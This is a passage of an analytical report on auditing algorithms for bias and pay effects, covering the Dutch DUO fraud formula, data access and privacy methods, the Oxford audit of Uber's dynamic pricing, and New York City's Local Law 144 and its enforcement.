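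DUO was also an easy test of the method because the researchers clustered students by the same three features that the formula used. A formula that adds points for vocational education is almost certain to produce clusters with different ratings. Their simulations show that predictions can differ between clusters even when the actual outcome does not. Anyone who had read DUO's published criteria could have listed much the same groups. The method should be more useful for a system with hundreds of inputs, like Rotterdam's welfare model.

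The analysis also left out 34,050 students whose risk DUO had classed as unknown. In 2019 such students were 22% of the total. The method found two clusters that year, and the one with more high-risk ratings again had a larger share of students with a non-European background. The clusters did not reveal that the formula was, on average, slightly less likely to rate students with that background high risk.

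A more basic limitation is that students with the same education, age and distance always end up in the same cluster, so the clusters would not show whether staff had treated two such students differently because of their origins. Holstege and colleagues also applied the method to the formula's ratings rather than to the staff's selections, where the disparity was larger. They present the tool as a starting point for experts, who must still decide whether a difference is discrimination.

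### What protected data can still show

Operators that do hold sensitive data often refuse to share it on privacy grounds, or offer auditors a protected version. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested how such protection affects an audit. The researchers trained models on records of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income New Yorkers, and measured the racial disparities using the best data available. They then repeated the audits with protected or incomplete data. The original disparities were fairly small, so they also created versions with large ones.

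Tables of totals by group worked well, even with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published figures so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. A parameter called ε sets the amount of noise. In this study, the noise changed each count by 1/ε people on average, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.05. An error of 2 matters little in a count of several hundred. Audits were reliable at ε = 0.5 with 1,000 records, and at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000.

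Synthetic data did much worse. To produce it, a program learns the patterns in the real records and generates artificial ones. The researchers tried four such programs, and all of them understated the disparities. In the data from one, PrivBayes, treatment looked equal even when the researchers had built a large disparity into the original data. An operator who used synthetic data in good faith could therefore hide the disparity the auditor was looking for. This is a practical concern because the consultancy Deloitte and Algorithm Audit itself have both promoted synthetic data for audits.

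Real individual records gave good results if they were complete and numerous. When Black people were 7 percentage points more likely to be labelled future reoffenders, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 pointed to a bias against white people instead. Removing an important input before running the model could also hide a large disparity, and auditors often cannot tell that an input is missing because they do not know what the model uses.

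A companion article, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), recommends that organisations publish totals by group as a minimum, and let auditors analyse the real records in a secure environment. The DUO case supports both recommendations, because totals were enough to show that the manual selection increased the disparity, but not to explain why.

All these simulations assume that somebody has recorded each person's race. In the Netherlands, the statistics office could supply the missing information. An employer that has never asked its applicants about ethnicity has no ethnicity data to protect or publish.

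### Whether people would share the data

Applicants could instead tell their ethnicity to an organisation they trust. That organisation and the employer could then measure bias together using multi-party computation, a form of encrypted joint calculation, as He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*. The trusted organisation turns each applicant's answer into a number x, picks a random number r, and makes two pieces, x + r and x − r. If x is 2 and r is 37, the pieces are 39 and −35. The organisation keeps one piece and gives the employer the other. The two pieces average to x, but neither reveals x alone. The organisation's and the employer's computers then calculate each group's selection rate without reconstructing any individual's answer in readable form. In this version, the trusted organisation creates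 both pieces, so applicants still have to trust it to delete the original answer.

He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed 795 responses. Participants rated features of such a scheme on a seven-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Average acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| The same, with the data split between organisations | 86 |
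| Storage by a research centre | 77 |
| Storage by a specialised company | 57 |
| Monitoring by auditing agencies and regulators | 74 |
| Monitoring by the company that makes the hiring system | 64 |
| Sharing demographic data only | 67 |
| Sharing demographic data, hiring decisions and qualifications | 75 |
| No payment | 40 |
| A $5 gift card | 80 |

People were more willing to share a larger set of data than a smaller one. The researchers suggest that participants thought the larger set would do more to make hiring fair. When asked directly what mattered most, participants put privacy protection first and payment last, but payment had the most influence when they chose between complete schemes. This complicates the idea of consent, because the people most easily persuaded by a payment may be those who most need the money.

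Non-white participants were more accepting than white participants of a scheme with only basic protection (80 against 74). This is encouraging, because audits often have too little data on minorities. But the participants were answering hypothetical questions on a paid survey site, after an introduction explaining how donated data can help detect bias. The scores are average ratings, not the percentage of applicants who would take part.

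Encryption also cannot correct for bias in who chooses to answer. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group X and 380 of 1,000 from group Y. The true impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. If everyone who was selected shares their ethnicity but only half of those rejected do, the measured selection rates are 67% and 55%, and the ratio rises to 0.83, so the employer would appear to pass.

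### What European law allows

He and colleagues described the European rules as they stood in February 2026. By default, the GDPR prohibits using special categories of data, in particular without valid consent, which people must give freely. Some legal scholars doubt that a job applicant can freely consent to an employer's request, because refusing might seem risky. Age and gender are not special categories, as Holstege and colleagues point out, so this prohibition does not stop an auditor from comparing men with women or older people with younger ones.

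Under an exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, providers (roughly, vendors) of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, may use special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must apply safeguards such as state-of-the-art security and privacy protection. The exception does not give outside auditors a right to the data or oblige anyone to answer a question about their ethnicity.

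The exception also covers only "training, validation, and testing data sets". That seems to include a vendor's tests of a model before release, but it may not include a study of how an employer's real applicants fared afterwards, which is the evidence an audit of outcomes needs. Holstege and colleagues add that how the exception fits with the GDPR remains legally uncertain, which gives a cautious company a reason not to collect the data.

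## Audits built on data that workers and users collect

European data protection law makes ethnicity hard to record, but it also entitles everyone to a copy of the data an organisation holds on them, which they can get by making a data subject access request. An auditor can learn little about a system from one person's records, but can pool the replies to hundreds of requests to compare people and follow changes over time, without the operator's agreement.

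In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Uber pays its UK drivers. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. As far as they know, the only earlier large audit of this kind was a campaign to examine Germany's main credit score.

Uber used to calculate UK fares from time and distance and keep a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole UK. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the time, the location and other factors, some of which it does not disclose. It also removed fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid, so drivers could no longer work out Uber's cut of a trip.

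### From a signed mandate to a dataset

The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit run by James Farrar, a former Uber driver. Each driver signed an affidavit authorising WIE to request and receive their data from Uber on their behalf, for advocacy and research. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, from different parts of its systems and in no helpful order. The researchers wrote a program to clean and join the files, and ran it in WIE's office on a laptop that only a senior staff member could use.

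Before any data went to Oxford for the audit, another program removed names, email addresses and other sensitive details. It also replaced each driver's Uber ID with a code that the driver or WIE could trace back to a person, but the researchers could not. A data transfer agreement covered the transfer, and the university's ethics committee approved the study.

The data was hard to get despite the legal right to it. Binns and colleagues say getting a reply often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille until 2019, says the company refused his data requests or met them only in part. He and his union then turned to PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers use their data rights. A researcher without such a partner would struggle to repeat the Oxford audit.

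### What the drivers wanted to know

Two of the researchers regularly spent days in WIE's office and also attended union meetings and protests. They turned some of the data into simple graphs and showed them to 15 drivers, all WIE members, in a session that a researcher and an organiser led together.

The drivers wanted to know whether their monthly pay was falling, because this could help them decide whether to leave. They thought Uber had recruited too many new drivers, which cost the company nothing but left drivers waiting longer for trips. Several doubted that Uber still kept only 25% of fares. One had learned from a passenger that she paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Others suspected the app offered fewer trips to drivers who turned some down.

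The researchers based the audit on these concerns, measuring hourly pay, Uber's share of fares, waiting time, the proportion of offers that drivers accepted, and how well past experience predicted pay. None of these is a standard fairness measure such as an impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups. That comparison would have been of little use to the drivers, whose main complaint was about how Uber treated all of them.

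### Two definitions of an hour's work

Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out. An Employment Tribunal ruled that drivers are also working while they are logged in and available for a trip, and the UK Supreme Court upheld this view in 2021. Uber still pays only for working time as it defines it. Suppose a driver earns £120 in eight hours logged in and available, five of them spent driving to passengers or carrying them. Hourly pay is £24 by Uber's definition and £15 by the Tribunal's.

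From 2020 to 2024, the drivers' records showed average earnings of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the Tribunal's. One driver called the Tribunal's line on the graph "the real line". Both figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs, so the audit does not show how many drivers earned less than the minimum wage.

The choice of definition also affects how much pay appears to have fallen. The first two rows below show the researchers' inflation-adjusted averages. The third divides the Tribunal figure by the Uber figure to estimate the share of drivers' time on the app that Uber paid for.

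| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay, Tribunal definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Share of time on the app that was paid | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Longer waits therefore caused about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay by the Tribunal's definition, and lower pay for the time that Uber counts caused the rest. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. The paper reports that waiting has increased by over an hour a week since 2022, but the hourly figures imply an increase of about five hours a week for a driver with 24 paid hours. The paper's graph shows waiting time in hours per day, so "a week" may be a mistake for "a day".

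The records behind the Tribunal figure cover only Uber, so a driver who appears to be waiting may be working through a rival app. If more drivers began using two apps at once, waiting time on Uber would rise even if drivers were not idle for longer.

### Uber's share of the fare

The records included passengers' fares, which the app no longer showed to drivers. Uber had not labelled each payment with the trip it belonged to, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. After dynamic pricing began, Uber's share varied widely. On some trips it took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

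The University of Oxford (2025) announced that Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%. The 29% is the median, so Uber kept more than this on half of the trips. The mean was still 25%, which Binns and colleagues accept as support for Uber's claim that its average share had not changed.

But Uber's average share per trip can stay the same while it keeps more of the total fares. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £13 of the £40, or 32.5%. The audit found that Uber did take a larger share of more expensive trips. After paying the driver, Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, an increase of 38%.

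Dynamic pricing probably does not account for all of that increase. The earlier period includes 2020, when Uber's commission in these records was still 20%. A rise from 20% to 25% would by itself increase Uber's takings from the same fares by a quarter. The paper mentions adjusting hourly pay for inflation but does not mention adjusting these amounts. The researchers also could not use the year just before dynamic pricing, because from February 2022 the fare field in Uber's files no longer matched what passengers paid. They confirmed with drivers and passengers that it was correct again from February 2023.

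### Whether experience still helped

Drivers learn over the years which times and places pay well. To test whether this knowledge still held, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year from more than 60 facts about each trip. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

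A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 when tested on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers conclude that dynamic pricing may have made drivers' experience much less useful. However, a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 trips well (0.89), so drivers could perhaps learn the new patterns.

Other results in the same table make this conclusion doubtful. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had made old data useless, these models should have failed too. A score as low as −54 suggests that some predictions were wildly wrong, which could happen if Uber changed how it recorded one of the inputs, as it did with fares in 2022. The drivers' complaints about unpredictable pay may still be right, but this test is weak evidence for them.

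### Volunteers, and other changes in 2023

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and the 258 in the audit had all chosen to sign up with WIE. The number of trips does not make up for this, because thousands of trips by one driver provide little information about other drivers. The sample was also young, with about 58% under 40, compared with 32% of all licensed private hire drivers in London, though a 2019 study using Uber's records put the share of Uber drivers under 40 at 52%.

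Comparing the same drivers before and after the change removes some of the problem. Of the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before to a year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Uber's replies to the access requests date from October 2023 onwards, so drivers whose pay had just fallen may have been more likely to sign up, but those who had already quit over low pay are probably missing. Even a random sample of 114 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points around the 82% who earned less.

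The effects of dynamic pricing are also hard to separate from those of other changes in 2023. If Uber recruited thousands of drivers that year, as people in the session believed, waits would have grown under the old pricing too. Binns and colleagues say that their design lets them attribute the new variation in Uber's share to dynamic pricing, but not isolate the pricing's effect on pay or waiting time.

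A comparison between London and cities that switched later might have helped, but Uber never announced the dates and most of the drivers worked in London. The starting date is also disputed. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page recruiting drivers for a lawsuit, says that Uber made its UK commission variable in 2022. If so, the audit's "before" year was already affected, and its before-and-after comparison may understate the change.

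This matters less to a driver deciding whether to quit, who mainly needs to know that hourly pay has fallen. Uber also controls both its prices and how many drivers it recruits. But a court deciding on compensation for dynamic pricing needs to know how much of the fall the pricing caused.

Uber told the BBC that some of the claims were "totally false" and that it did not recognise the figures (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that Uber also said UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same months of 2024. That increase does not refute the main finding, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers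 or they work longer. Uber has the records of all its drivers and could settle the question by publishing average hourly pay under both definitions.

Some of the campaign's claims also go beyond the audit's findings. WIE estimated that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025. According to TaxiPoint, WIE based this estimate on a rise in Uber's global commission from 20% to 30%, but the audit found a mean commission of 25% in the UK.

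### Collecting data without an access right

Researchers in the United States have had to find other ways to get drivers' records. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built with a Colorado union that wanted evidence for a pay transparency bill. The researchers first proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report their fares. Drivers rejected this because a passenger's complaint could lead Uber to remove them from the app.

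The team instead used Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves workers' pay records after they log in through it. To check the data, one researcher drove for Uber with another as the passenger, and they compared Argyle's figures with what each had seen in the app. The tool could not cover Lyft because Lyft's data did not include fares.

The union recruited 45 drivers, who supplied records of 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. Uber's average share was 30%, but this is not comparable with the British 25%, because Calacci and colleagues removed rides on which Uber lost money. Uber's share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and had fallen to about 24% in 2024. On rides with surge pricing, when high demand raises fares, the most common share was 39%, compared with 27% on other rides, but the average was 31%, close to the 30% for all rides.

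In a survey, the drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, when it actually kept 33%, and they thought 21% would be fair. Calacci and colleagues report that when the data did not support the organisers' arguments, the organisers looked for other data that matched their members' accounts. The organisers also found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more, more useful than averages. Choosing evidence this way is normal in a campaign, but it gives researchers a good reason to publish the full results themselves.

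Workers can also photograph their screens. The Shipt Calculator let workers for the delivery company Shipt pool their pay data and track their earnings after the company introduced a new pay algorithm. *Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland built it with a worker organisation. Binns and colleagues, who modelled parts of their audit on the calculator, say data from it showed that the new algorithm's effect on pay varied between workers, much as the effect of dynamic pricing did at Uber.

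Workers and users can take screenshots without a legal right to data or help from an intermediary, but screenshots capture only what the app shows. Organisers in Colorado found them laborious to collect. Uber's offers to drivers disappear after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrive while the driver is on the road, so the FairFare team decided not to study the offers. Companies tend to dismiss screenshots as hand-picked examples.

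Users of other services can donate data in similar ways. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes Robin, a browser plug-in that recorded what personalised sites showed people who had agreed to install it. Researchers cannot vary one characteristic of real users at a time, as they could with the fake TikTok accounts.

Pay records also leave out much of what matters to workers. *Gig2Gether* describes a week-long trial in which 16 workers from three platforms could share written experiences as well as earnings. They were willing to share both with policymakers, especially information about safety and pay. In *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), policy experts wanted to measure the causes of stress, while workers cared more about learning from each other how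 to cope. A dataset built for one purpose may not help much with the other.

### Consent and representation

The Uber drivers gave stronger consent than the people in any audit discussed so far. Each driver named an organisation, authorised it to make a particular request and knew that the data would serve advocacy and research, whereas the pymetrics applicants and the Dutch students had no part in arranging the audits of their records. FairFare drivers could also have all their data deleted at any time, but deletion cannot remove a driver's influence from results that are already public. They had to trust Argyle as well as the researchers.

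The drivers had no such choice about dynamic pricing. One said that "we all agreed", because "we do not have any other option".

An organisation that holds the data can also protect the people who supplied it. Uber could retaliate against a driver who complained alone, but the audit reports only combined results. A court could still order the FairFare team to reveal who took part. Some drivers did not join despite the union's reassurances, and those who most fear losing their income may be the least likely to do so.

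WIE's role raises the question about independence that any hired auditor faces. The BBC says WIE commissioned the study, while the University of Oxford calls it a collaboration and the paper credits an Oxford research programme with funding it. WIE helped choose the questions and uses the answers in its campaigns. Its involvement does not make the numbers wrong, and the researchers published their code and data so that others could check them.

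WIE's Dutch branch, WIE International, has since sued Uber in Amsterdam over dynamic pay. It says it represents thousands of drivers (La Nación, *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema*). For the case, it commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and £3.44 an hour in real terms (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The hourly loss is close to the audit's £3.14, but someone else needs to check Oxera's estimate because one side commissioned it for a lawsuit.

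British unions have mostly endorsed the audit. The GMB said the audit appeared to support what its members had reported, according to TaxiPoint's *GMB Union backs call for action on Uber’s dynamic pricing model*. The Trades Union Congress's *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026) calls the audit the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK and sets out 11 workers' own accounts. WIE also supplied some of the material for that report, so it is not an independent check on the audit.

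None of these organisations has a clear mandate from the drivers who gained. WIE wants dynamic pay banned, but 21 of the 114 drivers earned more per hour after dynamic pay began, and drivers who joined later had higher hourly pay than those who had stayed throughout. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers would lose their work if Uber dealt with having too many drivers by cutting their number. Passengers were not consulted either, although the records include their fares. They might welcome a limit on Uber's share, but higher wages could also raise their fares.

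## What audits required by law have reported

Uber does not publish what its drivers earn per hour, so they had to pool their own records. A law can instead require an operator to have its system audited and to publish the results. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers some hiring software, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

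### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use statistics, machine learning or AI to assess people for hiring or promotion and which substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover a score that is given the same weight as a recruiter's opinion.

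The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Screening counts as an employment decision, but searching a résumé bank for people who have not applied does not. The law covers only jobs tied to an office in the city.

An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

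The scoring rate can miss a large gap, because few employers advance half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33. For a scoring tool, the law requires only the ratio based on the median.

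The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rate and ratio for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is still responsible for making sure one exists.

Several employers may pool their data for one audit, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide adverse impact, as the pymetrics records showed, so an employer could publish a reassuring ratio that is little evidence of the results for its own applicants.

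Employers that use such a tool must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of its use and of the qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, for instance for a disability. Wright and colleagues explain that employers need to offer an alternative only if another law requires one, so applicants not covered by such a law can avoid the tool only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes the accommodation provision as a right to opt out.

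Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit reports a ratio of 0.3 may keep using the tool if it publishes the figure. The law relies on publicity. In principle, applicants will avoid employers with poor results, and employers and vendors will want fairer tools. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and Ogletree points out that an amendment to New York State's human rights law makes it riskier to keep using a tool after data have shown a disparate impact.

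### The results of 116 audits

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stronger rules, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

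By early November 2024, researchers had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover what some of that software does.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The researchers also looked separately at each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of these sets of results. None of the sets by sex alone had a ratio that low. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by more than the rule allows. The other sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern.

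These figures and an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues, that 96% of the 386 ratios they collected were above 0.8, can both be true because an audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 18 ratios and each independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the audit has a 52% chance of containing at least one low ratio. This calculation is only an illustration, since real ratios are not independent and the two teams had different samples.

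A low ratio in one of these audits is also weak evidence of bias if the group is small, and the city does not require a significance test. The 53% of audits therefore deserve a closer look, but some of the tools they cover may treat groups alike.

Other problems make tools look better than they are. The law defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because the auditor had divided by the rate of a group that was not the most selected. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third has a ratio of 0.70 under the law, but 0.84 if the auditor divides by 50%. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, which explained in the audits how it had combined the data.

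If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use "test data", and the city requires only an explanation of where the data came from. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither could learn from the data how the tool treats real applicants.

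JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington also seemed to use some of the same analyses in their reports on HireVue tools, without disclosing it. The 116 audits therefore contain less independent evidence than 116 separate analyses would. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for, so a rejected applicant would not know whether the figures applied to them.

### How missing data can turn a pass into a fail

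In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits lacked this information for a large majority of applicants. The city forbids auditors to use inferred data, so they may not guess race from names.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change each ratio. Suppose a tool selected s of the n known applicants from a group, and the race of another x applicants is unknown. If all x belong to the group, its true selection rate is between

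s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper one that it selected all of them. For example, an audit might report these results:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Race unknown | 40 | not published | not published |

The published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. If all 40 unknown applicants were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 90/240 = 37.5% and the ratio would be 0.75, which fails. If the tool selected all 40, the ratio would be 1.08. If the unknown applicants instead had the same racial mix as the others, 20 would be Black. Even if the tool rejected all 20, the ratio would be 0.82, which still passes.

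With the first method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% under the milder assumption. Both figures depend on the tool having rejected all the missing members of a group, so neither estimates how many tools fail. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiian applicants, a few missing records could produce almost any ratio. The researchers want audits to report these bounds and the selection rate among people of unknown race. An auditor with the tool's records could easily calculate that rate, and it could narrow the range.

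### Employers that published nothing

Most employers have published no audit, and the law makes it nearly impossible to find out why. In Wright and colleagues' study, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score. Some employers may also have posted a report where nobody could find it, or sent the notice by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a researcher can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the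 others are breaking the law.

An employer with a poor result has a reason to keep it private, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost more. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why so many of the published ratios they found were above 0.8. If so, the 116 audits probably understate the disparities among all the tools in use.

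The law may have changed some employers' behaviour before anyone enforced it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some had avoided AI hiring tools altogether. This could help or harm applicants, depending on what replaced the tools. If human recruiters did, employers do not have to publish impact ratios for them.

In interviews by Lara Groves and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law leaves enough room for interpretation to let bad actors choose favourable data. The employer who hires the auditor often leases the tool, so neither can inspect the vendor's code or training data.

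### How the city enforced the law

The city's enforcement had relied mainly on complaints. DCWP told the City Council in early testimony that it had received few and would take "an education-first approach". In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement was ineffective.

One reason for the lack of complaints was that many did not get through. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes one call in which the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and employers that ignore the law are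 unlikely to have told them that they use one.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, taking their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the independence of the auditors and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews and had not asked the city's technology office for help.

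The Comptroller found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies where the city had found one, which is good evidence that the city's checks were superficial. These figures don't show how common violations are, because the 17 were only potential violations and all 32 companies had at least published something. The Comptroller also looked for other possible violators in federal discrimination cases and complaints about vendors, which the city could have done too.

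DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 cases. The main weakness would remain, because DCWP would still depend on applicants to report tools they cannot see. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which conducted many of the audits with ratios above 1. DCI sells audits under this law, so it would benefit if employers expected stricter enforcement.

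Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight within DCWP, though the complaints it describes concern consumer protection law. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists it as in committee.

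Other new measures cover the city's own use of AI. The New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) describes a package that creates an office to oversee city agencies' AI systems and a public directory of the systems it has reviewed. *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring. These measures address reliance on self-reporting, a weakness that also affects Local Law 144. A separate state audit found that agencies report their own AI tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

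The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes laws in two other states, neither of which requires regular audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. It requires notice but doesn't make employers measure disparities. New York does, though it doesn't limit the disparities they find. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires detailed notices instead of an audit. Courts there may consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some reason to test.

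### Public auditors with a right of access

The Comptroller could examine DCWP's records, interview its staff and compare the agency's conclusions with the evidence, none of which an applicant could do. Public auditors elsewhere have used similar powers to examine algorithms directly. The Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent body established by the Dutch constitution, can demand information from ministries and decides for itself what to investigate.

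In 2022 the Court tested nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies against a framework it had published the year before, which covers governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Unlike a New York employer, an agency under this kind of audit cannot avoid it by deciding that its software is out of scope.

The Court's requirements mostly concern how an agency controls its system, for example whether it checks for bias. An algorithm could meet them and still cause unequal outcomes. Similarly, pymetrics had sound checks on new models, but researchers later found disparities among real applicants. Public auditors generally have little authority over private companies. The Comptroller could criticise how the city supervised employers, but had to judge the employers from their websites and other public documents.

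### Audit duties in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. The Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024, and the first large platforms published their audit reports late that year.

Platforms must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor examines whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates, and must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. Local Law 144 does not require the auditor to reach a verdict or anyone to respond to the audit.

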